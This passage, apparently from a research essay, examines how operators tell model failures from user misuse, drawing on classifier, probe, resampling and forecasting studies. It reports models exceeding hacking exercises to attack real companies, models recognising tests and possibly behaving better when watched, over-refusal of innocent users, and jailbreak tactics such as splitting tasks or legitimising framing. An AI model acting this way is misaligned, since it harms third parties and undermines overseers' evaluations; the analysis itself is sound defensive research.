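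The grader's mistakes complicate this further. A grader that marked one harmless reply in 2,000 as unsafe would add 50 false cases per 100,000, nearly half the reported total for sexual content. OpenAI had validated its graders before using them, but even a very low error rate could distort a count as small as four cases per 100,000.

### Unrequested sexual content

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, provide some of the clearest accounts of unwanted sexual content. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the companion chatbot Replika, written between 2017 and 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 negative ones. They used GPT-3.5 to find complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, then read the 1,040 reviews it flagged and confirmed 800.

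Complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies for its male avatars. They fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. This complaint rate can't be converted into a failure rate, because one review may describe hundreds of conversations, many users who had a bad experience won't have written a review, and some who complained may have left out what they typed first.

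Still, the user's behavior doesn't easily explain some of the complaints. In 79 reviews, the chatbot turned sexual early, in one case within five minutes. In 85, it ignored a setting or command that should have prevented this; one user had chosen the "brother" option so that the chatbot wouldn't flirt. Another 93 reviews described romantic or sexual advances followed by an offer of a paid subscription. Those 93 reviews point to the operator's product design at least as much as to the model.

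The base-rate problem also appeared in the study on a small scale. GPT-3.5 wrongly picked about 0.7% of the irrelevant reviews (240 of roughly 34,000), but relevant reviews were so rare that these errors made up 23% of its picks.

Similar complaints appear in *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI romance. Many posters described unsolicited or exaggerated advances, including abrupt jumps into explicit content.

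In August 2025 a reporter testing Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, got nudity without asking for it in words. According to The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), the reporter typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and received more than 30 still images. The reporter chose one of Swift in a skirt and halter top to turn into a video, then selected "spicy" from four presets. On this first attempt, the video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong. Some later attempts produced only suggestive movement, but in several others Swift lost most of her clothing.

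The request was not entirely innocent, because someone who selects "spicy" for a picture of a celebrity presumably expects something sexual. But the reporter hadn't asked for nudity, and xAI's preset produced it anyway. When the reporter asked directly for nude pictures, Grok's image generator returned blank squares. Clare McGlynn, a law professor quoted in the BBC's *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, said of the videos, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design."

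Attribution depends heavily on whether the log includes the preset. A reviewer who saw only the typed prompt and the video would conclude that the model had failed on an innocent request. A reviewer who also saw "spicy" might blame the user, because xAI's rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people, even though xAI itself offered the preset. Neither reviewer could tell how often this happens, because The Verge was testing the tool and did not count its attempts.

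### Measuring failures that are too rare to see

Measuring a failure rate of one in a million by ordinary sampling takes a very large sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, a tester needs about three million conversations (in general, three divided by the rate). To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the tester needs roughly 100 cases, which takes about 100 million conversations, the whole day's traffic in the invented example.

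OpenAI's method makes better use of past conversations. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, automatically removed account links and identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Graders identified the replies that broke a rule, and the share that did became the forecast for the new model. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

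OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for sexual content was 92 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 110. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 and the actual rate was 4.6. The worst forecast was for a dishonest use of the browser tool, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

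A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, did about as well overall. It gave a better forecast than the replay method in 9 of 20 categories, and the replay method had no significant advantage across all 20. The replay method was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half. An abuse team most needs a new base rate in these cases, because its old one has become wrong.

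With some changes, the method could estimate how often a model fails on innocent requests, a number that abuse teams lack. A developer could sort the conversations by whether the user was seeking prohibited content, then calculate the failure rate for the innocent ones. The sorting would have to be very accurate. In the invented example, if the developer misclassified half of the 10,000 malicious conversations as innocent, they would add 100 unsafe outputs to the 100 genuine failures, and the model would appear to fail on innocent requests twice as often as it does.

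The choice of conversations also limits what the method can find. OpenAI used only traffic from users who allow their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. People seeking prohibited content may well prefer temporary chats or refuse to share their data, which would leave too few of them in the sample. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss the one-in-a-million failures in the example.

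Outside researchers can attempt something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models. On average, the resulting rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of about three of those in real traffic. They were much less accurate for misbehaviour involving agents, which rarely appear in the old conversations. A sample of this size is also too small to reveal much about the rarest failures. If it contains no cases of a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate in the invented example.

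Another method, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to produce harmful text. They sampled replies from the altered model and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and each harmful reply was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model. Each then counts as a thousandth of a case, so the estimate is 0.05 cases in 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 replies to find one harmful example.

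Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but their main tests used harmful questions, so the results describe how often misuse succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 such questions when asked once. Over 10,000 sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The same procedure would work on an innocent prompt, but it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, and harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. A developer would have to repeat it over a representative set of innocent requests.

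Developers can also look for failures where they are likely to occur. OpenAI has used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to violate its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A user's unhappiness is some evidence that the reply was unwanted, so this could be a good way to collect model failures. But the sample leaves out users who said nothing and includes some who were angry about a refusal, so developers would have to correct for this before using it to estimate how common failures are.

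### Why laboratory rates may not match real traffic

Laboratory tests usually contain a much higher share of difficult prompts than real traffic does. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the relevant prompts, about 60 times the rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. An abuse team that used the test result as its base rate would overestimate the number of such outputs by a factor of about 60.

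The difference matters because the two rates don't always rise and fall together. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of sexual content on the challenging prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while in real traffic it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Among the 13 changes in disallowed content that were large enough to matter, the challenging prompts predicted the right direction 7 times, little better than chance, while the replay method did so 12 times.

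Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it classified 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the laboratory rate will be too low. Difficult prompts have the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from the laboratory result alone which effect is larger.

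Failure rates also depend on the product built around the model. The Alibaba team tested image generators without the filters that commercial services normally add, so its rates are probably higher than customers would see. Single-prompt tests can instead give rates that are too low, because they miss failures that develop over a long conversation. They also leave out any instructions from the operator, and a tutoring company and a companion app can get very different failure rates from the same model.

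Even a rate measured in real traffic goes out of date. In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models at the same time. An operator could avoid some of these problems by drawing 400 recent flags at random from its own queue, having reviewers establish the cause of each from the full conversation, and repeating this every few weeks. The estimated share of misuse would have a margin of error of at most five percentage points, not counting reviewers' mistakes about the cause.

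## Judging intent from the prompt, the conversation and the account

To determine the cause of a flag, a reviewer has to judge what the user wanted, which nobody can observe directly. An intent classifier estimates this from the data the service supplies, which may include the latest prompt, the whole conversation, the account's history, or the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. It usually returns a score between 0 and 1, sometimes with a category such as fraud or malware.

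Developers train these classifiers on examples labelled for prompt harmfulness (whether the request asks for something harmful), response harmfulness (whether the reply contains something harmful), or user intent (what the person wanted the reply for). These labels can differ within one exchange. If a novelist asks how a character might poison a rival, many people would label the prompt harmful, but the reply may be harmless and the novelist only wants it for a book.

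### The same words from two users

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety limits, pairs identical questions with different motives. In one example, about effective ways to make fire without matches, the innocent user is a camper who wants to learn survival skills, and the malicious user is planning a crime in a remote area and wants to be able to burn the evidence.

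A classifier that sees only the question must give both users the same score, because its input is the same. More training data can at best teach it what share of the people who ask this question mean harm. If one in 1,000 does, the ideal score for both the camper and the criminal is 0.001, which is accurate for the group but doesn't help anyone tell the two apart.

More context helps tell the two users apart only if it differs between them. It may not, because the criminal can easily leave out the crime and the camper may see no reason to mention a tent.

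### Labels for prompts, replies and intent

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier, released by Meta, that labels prompts and replies separately. Inan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that treated the two as separate moderation tasks. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should mark the prompt safe and the reply unsafe, under "criminal planning". Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and replies this way for training and evaluation.

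*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a label for whether the model refused. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a harm label can't tell them apart. Three people labelled each test item, and they agreed much more on whether the model had refused than on whether the prompt was harmful. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harmfulness and 0.50 for response harmfulness.

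Rao and colleagues describe the prompt task as identifying malicious intent, but their annotators labelled the harmfulness of the text. The test prompts were synthetic, so there were no real users whose intent could be checked. Newer classifiers still build on this work. *GLiGuard* (2026), a classifier small enough to run with little compute, uses WildGuard's training data and reports separate results for prompts and replies.

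The label on a prompt often differs from the label on the reply. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and collected 41,944 labelled replies. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the replies were harmful, and the two labels matched 50.46% of the time. Much of the gap came from models refusing bad requests. Some came from how "malicious" was defined. More than four in five of the "malicious" prompts came from collections where the label meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not involve asking for anything harmful.

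At least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts. All seven did so for only 18 of those prompts, and just one did for 159. If services count only unsafe outputs, two people who send the same malicious prompt to different services can therefore end up with different records, and the one whose model refused will look innocent.

However, these labels would not reliably identify model failures. The grading model labeled each reply by whether it complied with a malicious intent. If an innocent user asked about tigers and the reply recommended theft, there would be no malicious intent to comply with, so a strict grader would mark the reply harmless.

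A scheme from Cisco avoids this problem by labelling intent and content separately over the whole conversation (Berlin and Swanda, 2026, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*). Intent means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content means that harmful material appears. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague has shown intent even if the model refuses. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to contain organised abuse, and the summary repeats it, the conversation is labelled "content without intent". This category also covers harmful replies the model produced on its own.

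They also wrote detailed rules, with more than 300 lines for harassment alone, and compared how three people and three AI models applied them. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous about intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models in 84. For harassment the figures were much closer, at 43 and 38. Some annotators had reacted to alarming words without following the rules. The models' consistency is useful, since two users who behave alike should get the same label, but it doesn't show that the label is right. Three models could agree about the question on making fire and still be wrong about the criminal who asked it.

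Another recent approach has the classifier write a guess at the user's goal before it decides whether the request is harmful. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 1,275 difficult prompts, wrote a sentence on each user's goal, and labelled the harm. Classifiers trained on these sentences had the best average results on five outside benchmarks among the systems tested. A reviewer can also check the written guess against the conversation, and can spot the mistake if the classifier writes "wants to break into a colleague's email" when the conversation shows a user locked out of their own account.

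But the annotators saw only the prompts, so their sentences were guesses too. Their agreement on harm was again 0.55, and their labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of prompts. The researchers had picked prompts that an earlier classifier was unsure about, so agreement on everyday traffic should be higher. But disputed flags are probably more like these difficult prompts.

### Reading the model's internal activity

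As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Running one takes little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. Researchers hoped probes would reveal when a model had represented a request as harmful but was going to answer it anyway.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested this hope on 15 open models with 38 versions of such monitors in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026). Their main test used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded to be misleading. Some harmful requests came with a respectable justification, and some harmless ones contained violent words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

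Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. These results are medians across the models.

| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, an existing monitor, reading activations at the end of the request | 23% |
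| A simple probe at the same point, trained on 2,000 examples of each kind | 31% |
| A classifier trained on the same examples that sees only the text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |
| Latent Guard reading activations just before the reply begins | 44% |

The monitor's apparent success in the last result came mostly from detecting that the model was about to refuse. The researchers showed this by comparing pairs of models on requests that one had refused and the other had answered. A monitor that measured harmfulness should rank these requests similarly in both models. Its scores at the end of the request largely did so, but its scores just before the reply followed each model's own decision to refuse or answer.

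The monitor could still beat the refusal count because the researchers had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed polite evasions and heavily sanitised answers. The search had counted 135 audited replies to harmful requests as answers, but only 13 of them gave harmful help.

A refusal and a flag from such a monitor should therefore not count as two independent pieces of evidence for attribution. One model, Qwen3-8B, initially declined the joking request about procrastination, and the monitor reading its activations just before the reply also flagged it. A reviewer who saw both in a log might think they confirmed each other, but both came from the same misreading of the joke.

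Google DeepMind got more encouraging results from probes built for a single purpose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. They compared the cyberattack probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts. The probe they selected for further work had the following error rates.

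| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags an innocent security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flags an innocent multi-turn conversation about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses a short attack request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack that develops over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack request disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

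The probe performed about as well as the language model overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and the language model for the uncertain 8% reduced the error further, though the margins of error were wide.

When setting the thresholds, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on an innocent security question, and they considered occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable. That is reasonable if a flag only blocks a reply, but much less so if flags count against an account, because security professionals would collect them just by doing their jobs. If a service received 100,000 security questions, of which 1,000 were attacks, then at the probe's error rates it would catch about 914 attacks and flag about 6,640 innocent questions, so only about 12% of the flags would be correct.

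The two studies don't contradict each other. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for one kind of harm and compared them with other classifiers, not with Gemini's own refusals. The probes read only the user's input, so they can't detect an attack script that the model wrote without being asked.

### Ambiguous requests and long conversations

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same help could serve a good or a bad purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) presents 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. It also rewords each dual-use prompt several times without changing its meaning. Averaged over 20 models, 53% of these groups of rewordings always got safe replies and 21% always got unsafe ones. In the remaining 25%, some wordings got a safe reply and others an unsafe one. An innocent user can therefore receive an unsafe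 output because of a trivial choice of words, and a malicious user has a reason to keep rewording a request.

Longer conversations give a classifier more evidence, but they also let malicious users spread a harmful task across many messages. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful tasks for computer-using agents into steps that look harmless separately. None of the safety classifiers flagged more than 5% of the tasks when shown only the first step, and the best flagged 27% when shown every step. An account with no flags may therefore belong to a malicious user who splits up tasks this way.

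Models also fail to take earlier unsafe requests into account. In case studies from *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on conversations that include images, several models refused an unsafe request and then gave detailed help when the user broke it into questions that looked legitimate on their own. The models were also too cautious to be useful to some benign users.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (*Useless but Safe?*, 2026) studied innocent users who get refused. They took 398 requests that sound harmful, gave each an innocent purpose, and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In one example, the user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. The models' first replies supplied 11% to 38% of the information the innocent purpose required. When users explained themselves, this rose to between 37% and 75%.

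The harmfulness of the replies also rose in all 14 models. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, Qwen3-Next-80B went from an average of 1.5 to 3.9. Part of the increase arose because the researchers scored each conversation by its worst reply, and longer conversations have more chances to produce a harmful one. Even so, the log of such a conversation would contain a suspicious request, a refusal, a justification and then a more harmful reply, just as it would if a user had successfully talked a model out of its rules. Zheng and colleagues didn't simulate malicious users offering the same justifications, so they didn't test how well models distinguish honest explanations from false ones.

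For agents, dividing intent into good and bad can be too crude. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) sorts 887 test cases into benign, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious. The out-of-scope category would suit someone who asks a shop's assistant for homework help, which the shop may not want but is hardly abuse. Of the 185 malicious cases, 81 involve indirect delivery, such as through an injected instruction, so the "malicious" label in those cases does not necessarily describe the user.

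### Evidence from the conversation and the account

When the prompt isn't enough, a reviewer can look at what the user did before and afterwards. The weight a reviewer should give a piece of evidence depends on how much more often malicious users produce it than innocent users do. Suppose 60% of malicious users reword a request after a refusal, and 30% of innocent users do. Rewording then doubles the odds of misuse, which raises a probability of 10% to only about 18%. An operator would have to measure these percentages in its own reviewed cases.

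Checking who raised the topic first is often the most useful step. In the tiger conversation, the model mentioned theft first. But a user can raise a topic without asking for anything harmful, for instance by pasting a threatening message and asking whether to report it. A malicious user can also hint until the model names the subject. The reviewer should therefore look for the first request for prohibited help, which may come much later than the first mention of the topic or not at all.

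Rewording after a refusal suggests persistence, but people also normally reword when someone misunderstands them. Zheng and colleagues based their simulated users on research into ordinary conversation, and those users rephrased, complained and explained. A reviewer can learn more from what the user changes. Someone locked out of a router may add the model number and ask about resetting it, while someone trying to get into a neighbour's network may remove only the word "neighbour". This isn't conclusive either, because an innocent user may remove a word after guessing that it triggered the filter.

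A user who repeatedly regenerates the reply to a prompt may be trying to get past a refusal, but people also regenerate to remove an extra finger from a picture or find a better ending for a story. Each attempt is another chance for the model to produce something unsafe. If 1% of images from a harmless prompt are unsafe, someone who generates 20 has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A reviewer can check whether the user stopped once the unsafe image appeared or kept looking for a harmless one. Stopping is ambiguous, because the user may have found what they wanted or closed the page in disgust.

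Saving an unsafe output may suggest that the user wanted it, and sharing or running it suggests this more strongly. But an app may save everything automatically, a user may keep a copy to report the problem, and a coding agent may run a script before the user has read it. A reviewer needs to know whether the user or the software performed the action, and whether the user had already seen the output.

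Linked accounts share something such as a payment card, a device or an internet address. A link to a banned account may mean that the same person has come back, or it may mean that a family shares a card, a school shares a connection, or someone bought a used phone. Even when both accounts belong to one person, the link only carries over the finding behind the earlier ban, including any mistake in it. For example, someone who was wrongly banned and opens a new account to finish their coursework will look like a ban evader.

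A stated profession is easy to invent, and models give more help to people who invent one. When Zheng and colleagues included the innocent purpose in the first message, models supplied 25% to 72% of the needed information, compared with 11% to 38% without it. In tests by Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, models typically refused 65% of harmful requests containing slang, misspellings or similar changes, but only 5% of those wrapped in a legitimising argument. Innocent users may also lie. For example, a student who is refused an answer about drug doses might claim to be a nurse because that seems the quickest way to finish an assignment. To a reviewer who discovers the lie, it will look like proof of bad intent.

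Verified identity, which OpenAI requires for Trusted Access for Cyber, is harder to fake. It makes users easier to hold responsible, and confirmed employment at a security firm makes a professional purpose more likely. Neither establishes the purpose of a particular request, because an employee can misuse their position and a thief can take over a verified account. OpenAI still forbids trusted users from stealing data or testing systems without permission. Lack of verification is very weak evidence of guilt, since a hobbyist may have no employer to vouch for them and others may not want to hand over a passport.

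Several of these signs can also have one cause. If the model wrongly refuses an innocent user's question, the user may reword it, regenerate the reply and mention their job, all within two minutes. A system that scores each action separately would count the model's one mistake as three suspicious signals against the account. The reviewer should treat the three actions as one event and first ask whether the refusal was justified.

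### Judging the output instead

Because intent is hard to establish, a developer can try to make the model's reply safe regardless of who asked for it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse largely based on the intent implied by the prompt. The paper gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", so a malicious user could have got the information by sounding more technical.

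Safe-completion training scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A fully unsafe reply gets zero however helpful it is, and a useless refusal gets a very low score, so the model scores highest when it gives as much help as the rules allow. When asked the engineering version of the question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications but pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

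Yuan and colleagues compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated their replies about equally safe (87% and 90%), but found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model in 30%. If models mistakenly refuse less often, fewer innocent users should end up rewording their requests and arguing in ways that look suspicious.

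General answers are not always safe. Uppaal and colleagues found that when models stayed on a risky dual-use topic but kept the answer high-level, 58% of the replies were still unsafe, compared with 19% when models turned the request into a safer task and answered that. These are averages over models from several developers. OpenAI didn't train most of the models, so the averages don't directly measure its method, but they do show that leaving out step-by-step instructions may not remove the danger.

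OpenAI also continued to judge intent. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. This judgement is fairly easy when the only consequence is a refusal, because the user has stated their purpose and a mistake only deprives them of an answer.

The output alone can't justify penalising a person. Suppose one user asks for working malware 50 times and gets 50 safe replies, while another asks for help with a login page and gets a password attack. Judged by outputs, the first account is clean and the second contains a violation. An operator can't fairly suspend either account until it has decided what that user wanted. Berlin and Swanda make the related point that a consumer chatbot may only need to block harmful content, while a company's security team may want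 a record of harmful intent even when the model refused.

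## Re-running the request to find what caused the output

A reviewer who can't establish what a user wanted can still test how the model responds to the request. Counterfactual resampling means running the model repeatedly on the original request and on edited versions to see what changes the rate of unsafe outputs. If the model gives an unsafe reply to an ordinary question a third of the time, the reviewer can explain the reply without assuming anything about the user's intent.

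A single re-run shows almost nothing about what caused an output, because models choose their words partly at random. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who repeated the exercise once would have had about a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that one sample of a model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell what influenced the result.

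### Setting up the test

Suppose a user asks a writing assistant for a scene in which a chemistry teacher scares off a burglar with whatever is in the supply cupboard, and adds "make it realistic". The reply includes working instructions for a poisonous gas. The service suspends the account, and the user appeals, saying they only wanted a scene.

The reviewer first restores what the model received, including the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt), every earlier turn of the conversation, and any files or stored notes about the user. The model version and settings must be exactly the same as in the original request. One setting, temperature, controls how often the model picks a less likely word. At a temperature of zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time, so the reviewer would learn little more from 200 runs than from one.

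The reviewer then samples many replies to the original request, changes one element of the request, and samples the same number again. If the reviewer changed two elements at once, either could explain a drop in the rate of unsafe replies. The reviewer excludes the reply that led to the suspension from the count, since the case came up for review only because that reply was unsafe.

Graders decide which replies break the rule without knowing which version of the request produced each one, because a grader who has just read a suspicious prompt may read more into the reply. Some replies, such as "yes, the second one is stronger", make no sense alone, so the grader needs a short, neutral summary of the request that is the same for every version.

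Graders also have to judge what a reply does, not whether its words match the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) makes this argument for agents that choose from numbered actions. In its example, an agent picks action 2 when 2 is the cautious choice. If an edit to the situation makes 2 the bold choice and the agent picks 2 again, its behaviour has changed although its output is identical.

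Finally, the reviewer compares the two versions' rates of unsafe outputs, p₁ and p₂. With n runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]. When both rates are near 30%, the margin is 28 percentage points with 20 runs of each version, 9 points with 200, and 3 points with 1,800.

These rates describe what tends to happen, while *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) examines what an agent would have done in one particular run if the user had worded the prompt differently. Its method treats the agent as choosing each word by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Reusing the same random numbers with a slightly edited prompt keeps the new run close to the old one. An abuse team will rarely have recorded those numbers, but it doesn't need them to find out whether an innocent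 user could easily have received the same output.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the reviewer makes 200 runs of each version of the request about the chemistry teacher.

| Version | Unsafe outputs | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 (30%) | |
| Neutral rewording | 58 (29%) | 1 point lower, plus or minus 9 |
| "Make it realistic" removed | 12 (6%) | 24 points lower, plus or minus 7 |
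| Earlier turns removed | 55 (27.5%) | 2.5 points lower, plus or minus 9 |
| A newer model version | 3 (1.5%) | 28.5 points lower, plus or minus 7 |

A neutral rewording, which asks for the same thing in different words, gives 58 unsafe outputs here. The one-point difference from the original wording is far smaller than the margin of error. The user's exact wording therefore made little or no difference, and the model fails on the task itself. Anyone who asked for a realistic scene of this kind would have had roughly a 30% chance of getting the instructions.

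In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, trivial wording changes sometimes switched replies between safe and unsafe, so a single rewording could be unrepresentative. Ten rewordings with 20 runs each would be more informative than one rewording with 200 runs.

If the neutral rewording had given only 1 unsafe output, the difference would be 29.5 points, plus or minus 6, and the wording would clearly matter. The user might have happened to use the phrase, or might have searched for one that worked. To tell which, the reviewer would have to look at the user's earlier attempts. Someone who wrote the phrase on the first try probably wasn't searching, unless they had copied it from a forum where people share ways around the filter.

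If the original request gives 0 unsafe outputs in 200 runs, the true rate is probably below 1.5% (three divided by 200). This fits either a rare failure or a user who regenerated the reply many times, and the recorded number of regenerations can help separate the two. Before relying on this result, the reviewer should check that the restored conversation matches the original, since a lost file or an updated system prompt could also make every reply safe.

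Removing "make it realistic" cuts the rate from 30% to 6%, so the phrase accounts for much of the original rate. But unlike a neutral rewording, this edit changes what the user asked for. A novelist might well have meant realistic dialogue, so the reviewer could also try "make the dialogue realistic". If the rate stayed at about 6%, the model had probably misread a request about style as a request for working chemistry.

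Removing the earlier turns barely changes the rate here. If it had lowered the rate to 5%, the reviewer would need to know who wrote the turns that mattered. When a story has drifted, the history may contain both the user's hints and the model's own escalation. The reviewer can separate their effects by replacing one party's passages with bland text while keeping the other's. Deleting the passages can leave a request such as "carry on" with nothing to refer to, which would lower the rate even if the content of those passages hadn't caused the output.

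The newer model gives 3 unsafe outputs on the same input, so a later change, perhaps in training, largely fixed the problem. Equal failure rates would not have ruled out a model failure, because both versions could have learned the same flaw from the same data. Comparing versions is more useful to engineers than to abuse teams, but an abuse team that tested an old complaint on the new model would wrongly conclude that the failure hardly ever happened.

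Removing one part of a request at a time can miss a cause if another part is enough to produce the same output. Suppose either the phrase or the earlier turns would be enough to make the model write the instructions. Removing just one would leave the rate at 30%, so the reviewer might conclude that neither was a cause. The rate would fall only if both were removed. Testing more edits also raises the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck. With four comparisons at the 95% level, that chance is up to about 19%, so a reviewer who finds one surprising result among many should repeat that comparison with new runs.

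### Cause and intent

Resampling can establish what caused an output, but not what the user intended. Like an intent classifier, the model receives only the user's words, so a novelist and a poisoner who send identical conversations each have a 30% chance of getting the instructions. Because P(unsafe output | conversation, malicious) equals P(unsafe output | conversation, innocent), an unsafe reply adds no evidence about motive once a reviewer has read the conversation up to that point. What the user did next can still add evidence, because a poisoner who gets a harmless scene has a reason to try again.

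The results are still useful because accusations and excuses often depend on a claim about the model. If the neutral rewording gives 58 unsafe outputs, the service can't argue that the user must have tricked the model with clever wording. The user may still have wanted the recipe, but the service would need other evidence of that. If the neutral rewording gives 1 unsafe output, and the user tried 40 wordings before finding the one that worked, the user can't convincingly claim that the model does this to everyone. The user could still claim to be a researcher testing the filter, though that would be less credible.

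### Anthropic's edited transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) is the fullest published use of this method. It covers four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

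The testers in these evaluations had asked for hacking, though not of real companies, and nobody suspected them of misuse. Anthropic wanted to know why the models had gone beyond the exercise. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, so the rates below don't indicate how often agents do harm that innocent users didn't ask for. An abuse team could copy the way Anthropic separated one possible cause from another.

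Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript off shortly before an important decision, changed or added some evidence, and let the model continue for one or more turns. A second model graded whether the first took the harmful action. When a continuation needed tools, a Claude model simulated the tools' responses. The researchers also read the models' chains of thought, interrupted the transcripts with questions, and examined the models' internal activity. They applied the full set of methods to three of the four incidents.

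In the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real company's website. The model's chain of thought described the site as real but part of the exercise. The researchers therefore tested adding evidence that the company was real and evidence that the model had no permission to access its systems.

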